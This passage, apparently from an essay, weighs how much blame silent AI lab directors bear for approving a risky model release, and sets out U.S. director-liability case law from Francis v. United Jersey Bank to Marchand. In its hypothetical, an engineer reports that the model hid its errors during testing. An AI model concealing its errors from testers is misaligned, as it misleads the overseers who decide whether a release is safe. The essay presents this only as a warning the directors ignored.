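How much a warning about group pressure adds to a director's blame depends on whether it gave her something to do. Warmke mentions philosophers who think that understanding our situations can improve how we respond to them, but participants in later studies were apparently no less obedient after Milgram's results became famous. A slide about the bystander effect in an induction talk should therefore add little to her blame. It should add much more if the board's secretary asked her on a form whether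 she would delay the release, and she left it blank to avoid a fuss.

### What makes it less bad

Fear of retaliation can reduce a director's blame or, in extreme cases, remove it. Brink cites the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, which excuses a person who gives in to a threat that someone of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. A threat of violence against a director's family could meet that standard. The prospect of losing a part-time seat could not, since she could give up the seat herself and tell her colleagues why. A director who would lose her main income or her place in a small profession falls between these cases. Her alternative is reasonable but painful, so she deserves less blame than a director who had nothing to lose.

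Even a director who is afraid to confront the founder may have safer options. She could pass her concern to the chair in confidence or ask for an outside review without giving her reasons. If she tried neither, her fear doesn't fully explain why she did nothing.

Deliberate concealment by managers is a much better excuse, provided the director asked sensible questions and had no reason to doubt the answers. But in the main example all five have doubts, so the concealment isn't complete. It can excuse a director for not knowing how serious the danger is, but not for keeping her doubt to herself.

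Inexperience reduces a director's blame most in her first few months, when she may not know which questions are normal or that she is allowed to speak to the safety team. This excuse weakens with each meeting she attends without learning more. Some of the blame also belongs to whoever chose her and gave her no preparation. Still, even a new director can say "I don't understand this test, and I can't approve the release until I do" if she is willing to look ignorant.

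Finally, a director who honestly agrees with a decision isn't guilty of suppressing an objection. She might put the risk of harm at 1%, expect the model to speed up the search for new medicines, and think the release justified. If the release causes harm, she may be to blame for poor judgment, or for nothing if her judgment was sound and the board was unlucky. The five directors in the example can't use this defence, because they doubted that the model was safe enough. Directors of real labs often could, and an outsider who sees only their silence couldn't tell whether they agreed or were hiding doubts.

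### Two silent directors

On the hypothetical board, any of the five directors can veto the release. One is a machine-learning researcher who has served for five years and owns shares in the lab. In the spring she attended a workshop on how boards misread silence. Three weeks before the vote, an engineer tells her in a message that the model has been hiding its errors during tests. At the meeting the others look relaxed, and she says nothing, assuming that the chair has seen the engineer's message and will raise it if it matters.

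Another director is a former diplomat who joined six weeks ago and owns no shares. The managers' summary doesn't mention the hidden errors, but its confident tone makes her uneasy. She writes to the head of testing, who replies that the remaining problems are minor. Then she calls the researcher and one other director. Both tell her they are comfortable with the release, and she too says nothing at the meeting.

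The researcher has an explanation but almost no excuse. She could have checked her belief about the chair with one message, but she never did. She misread her colleagues in just the way the workshop had described. She had three weeks, the knowledge to understand the danger and a veto that nobody could overrule. If the value of her shares influenced her, she is more to blame. She is also largely to blame for the diplomat's mistake, because when this new colleague asked her directly, she said she was comfortable.

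The diplomat has a good excuse. She asked people who should have known, and they gave her false or incomplete answers. Her remaining unease was a reason to request a short delay, and her veto would have let her insist on one, so she may deserve slight blame for not doing so. But her two colleagues' silence gave her strong grounds to think the unease came from her inexperience.

Small changes to the facts would alter these judgments. If the diplomat had felt the same unease and called nobody, she would lose most of her excuse, and only her being new would lessen her blame. If the founder had threatened to end the researcher's career, the researcher would deserve less blame for keeping quiet in the meeting, but hardly less for misleading the diplomat in a private call.

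Under majority rule, the researcher could add that she had needed two allies, but one had telephoned her and she had turned that ally away. The diplomat's excuse would become stronger, because two of the four people whose support she might have needed had already told her that they disagreed with her.

### How courts treat passive directors

The best-known American case on a passive director is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981). Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's reinsurance brokerage, which passed money between insurance companies. Her two sons ran it and took their clients' money as "shareholders' loans", which exceeded $12 million by the time the firm went bankrupt in 1975. Her husband had warned her that one of the sons would "take the shirt off my back". She had visited the office once and never read the annual accounts, which were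 three or four pages long and showed the loans openly.

Her defenders said that she was old, grieving, sometimes drank too much and was "psychologically overborne by her sons". This is close to a plea of group pressure. The trial court rejected it, finding that she was competent to act and had never made the slightest effort to do her job. The higher court upheld the judgment, which made her estate liable for nearly $9.9 million that the sons had taken.

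The Supreme Court of New Jersey also dismissed several excuses for a director's silence. A director who lacks the experience for the job should acquire the knowledge or refuse to act. She can usually rely on accounts prepared by others, but not when those accounts reveal the wrongdoing. By the same reasoning, a lab director couldn't rely on a summary that called a model ready for release if the previous page reported that the model hid its errors. Under New Jersey's statute, a director who attends a meeting is presumed to agree with what the board does unless she records her dissent. If she discovers something illegal, she must object, and she must resign if the company doesn't stop. Sometimes she must do more, such as threatening to sue.

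The court did require proof that her neglect had caused the loss. It contrasted the case with *Barnes v. Andrews*, in which Judge Learned Hand cleared an inattentive director because nobody could show that one person's diligence would have saved a badly run business. Mrs Pritchard's sons were stealing so blatantly that the trial court doubted they could have resisted "any moderately firm objection". A director outvoted four to one on a lawful release would have a much better argument that their own conduct did not cause the loss.

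*The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (Kesten and Kraakman, 2009) describes the ruling as restating the traditional majority view in American law that every director has a minimum duty to pay attention. Delaware law governs Anthropic and OpenAI, and Delaware courts require much more before holding a director liable for poor oversight.

In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would show the lack of good faith needed for liability. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they must have known that they weren't doing their duty. Delaware companies can also exempt directors from damages for carelessness in their charters, but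 not for bad faith.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) shows that the standard can be met. It concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder's claim go ahead because the complaint described a board with no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Safety is arguably as central to an AI lab as to an ice-cream maker, but a lab whose board has a working safety committee would be in a far stronger position than Blue Bell. Delaware's courts have also been reluctant to apply the oversight duty to ordinary business risks, so the duty may not cover a dangerous release that breaks no law.

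Delaware's legislature amended its corporate statute in March 2025, leaving the bad-faith standard unchanged but limiting the company records that stockholders can usually inspect, largely to formal ones such as minutes and board papers. Stockholders may still learn from those records that a board never discussed safety, as they did at Blue Bell. They are much less likely to learn that five directors privately had doubts, since people express such doubts in messages and phone calls.

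The gap between the New Jersey and Delaware standards looks like the dispute over culpable ignorance. New Jersey's court, like FitzPatrick, considered what Mrs Pritchard should have found out. Delaware's judges, like Rosen and Zimmerman, ask whether a director knew she was failing. But their reasons are practical and don't depend on what careless directors deserve. Capable people might refuse to serve if one oversight could ruin them, and judges who know how a decision turned out may find it too easy to call it reckless. Escaping liability in Delaware therefore doesn't show that a director did nothing wrong.

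Delaware's standard can even favor the more blameworthy of two directors. A director who reads the engineer's warning and ignores it has created evidence of bad faith. One who leaves the message unopened to avoid learning anything inconvenient is morally no better, but she may be legally safer unless somebody can prove why she didn't open it.

The law also restricts who can complain. Directors normally owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. Mrs Pritchard owed a duty to her firm's clients because the firm held their money in trust. People injured by an AI model usually have no such relationship with the lab's directors, but a director can still wrong them without owing them a fiduciary duty.

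Liability can also exceed blame. Levy argues that the state can justly punish people who aren't morally responsible, and courts awarding damages have even less need to match the sum to what a person deserves. Mrs Pritchard's sons had taken about $3.7 million by January 1973, before her husband died and her health collapsed, so she didn't have grief or illness as an excuse for ignoring it. They took much of the rest while she was grieving and, for six months, bedridden. One could think the court was right to make her estate pay for both periods and still blame her less for the later one.
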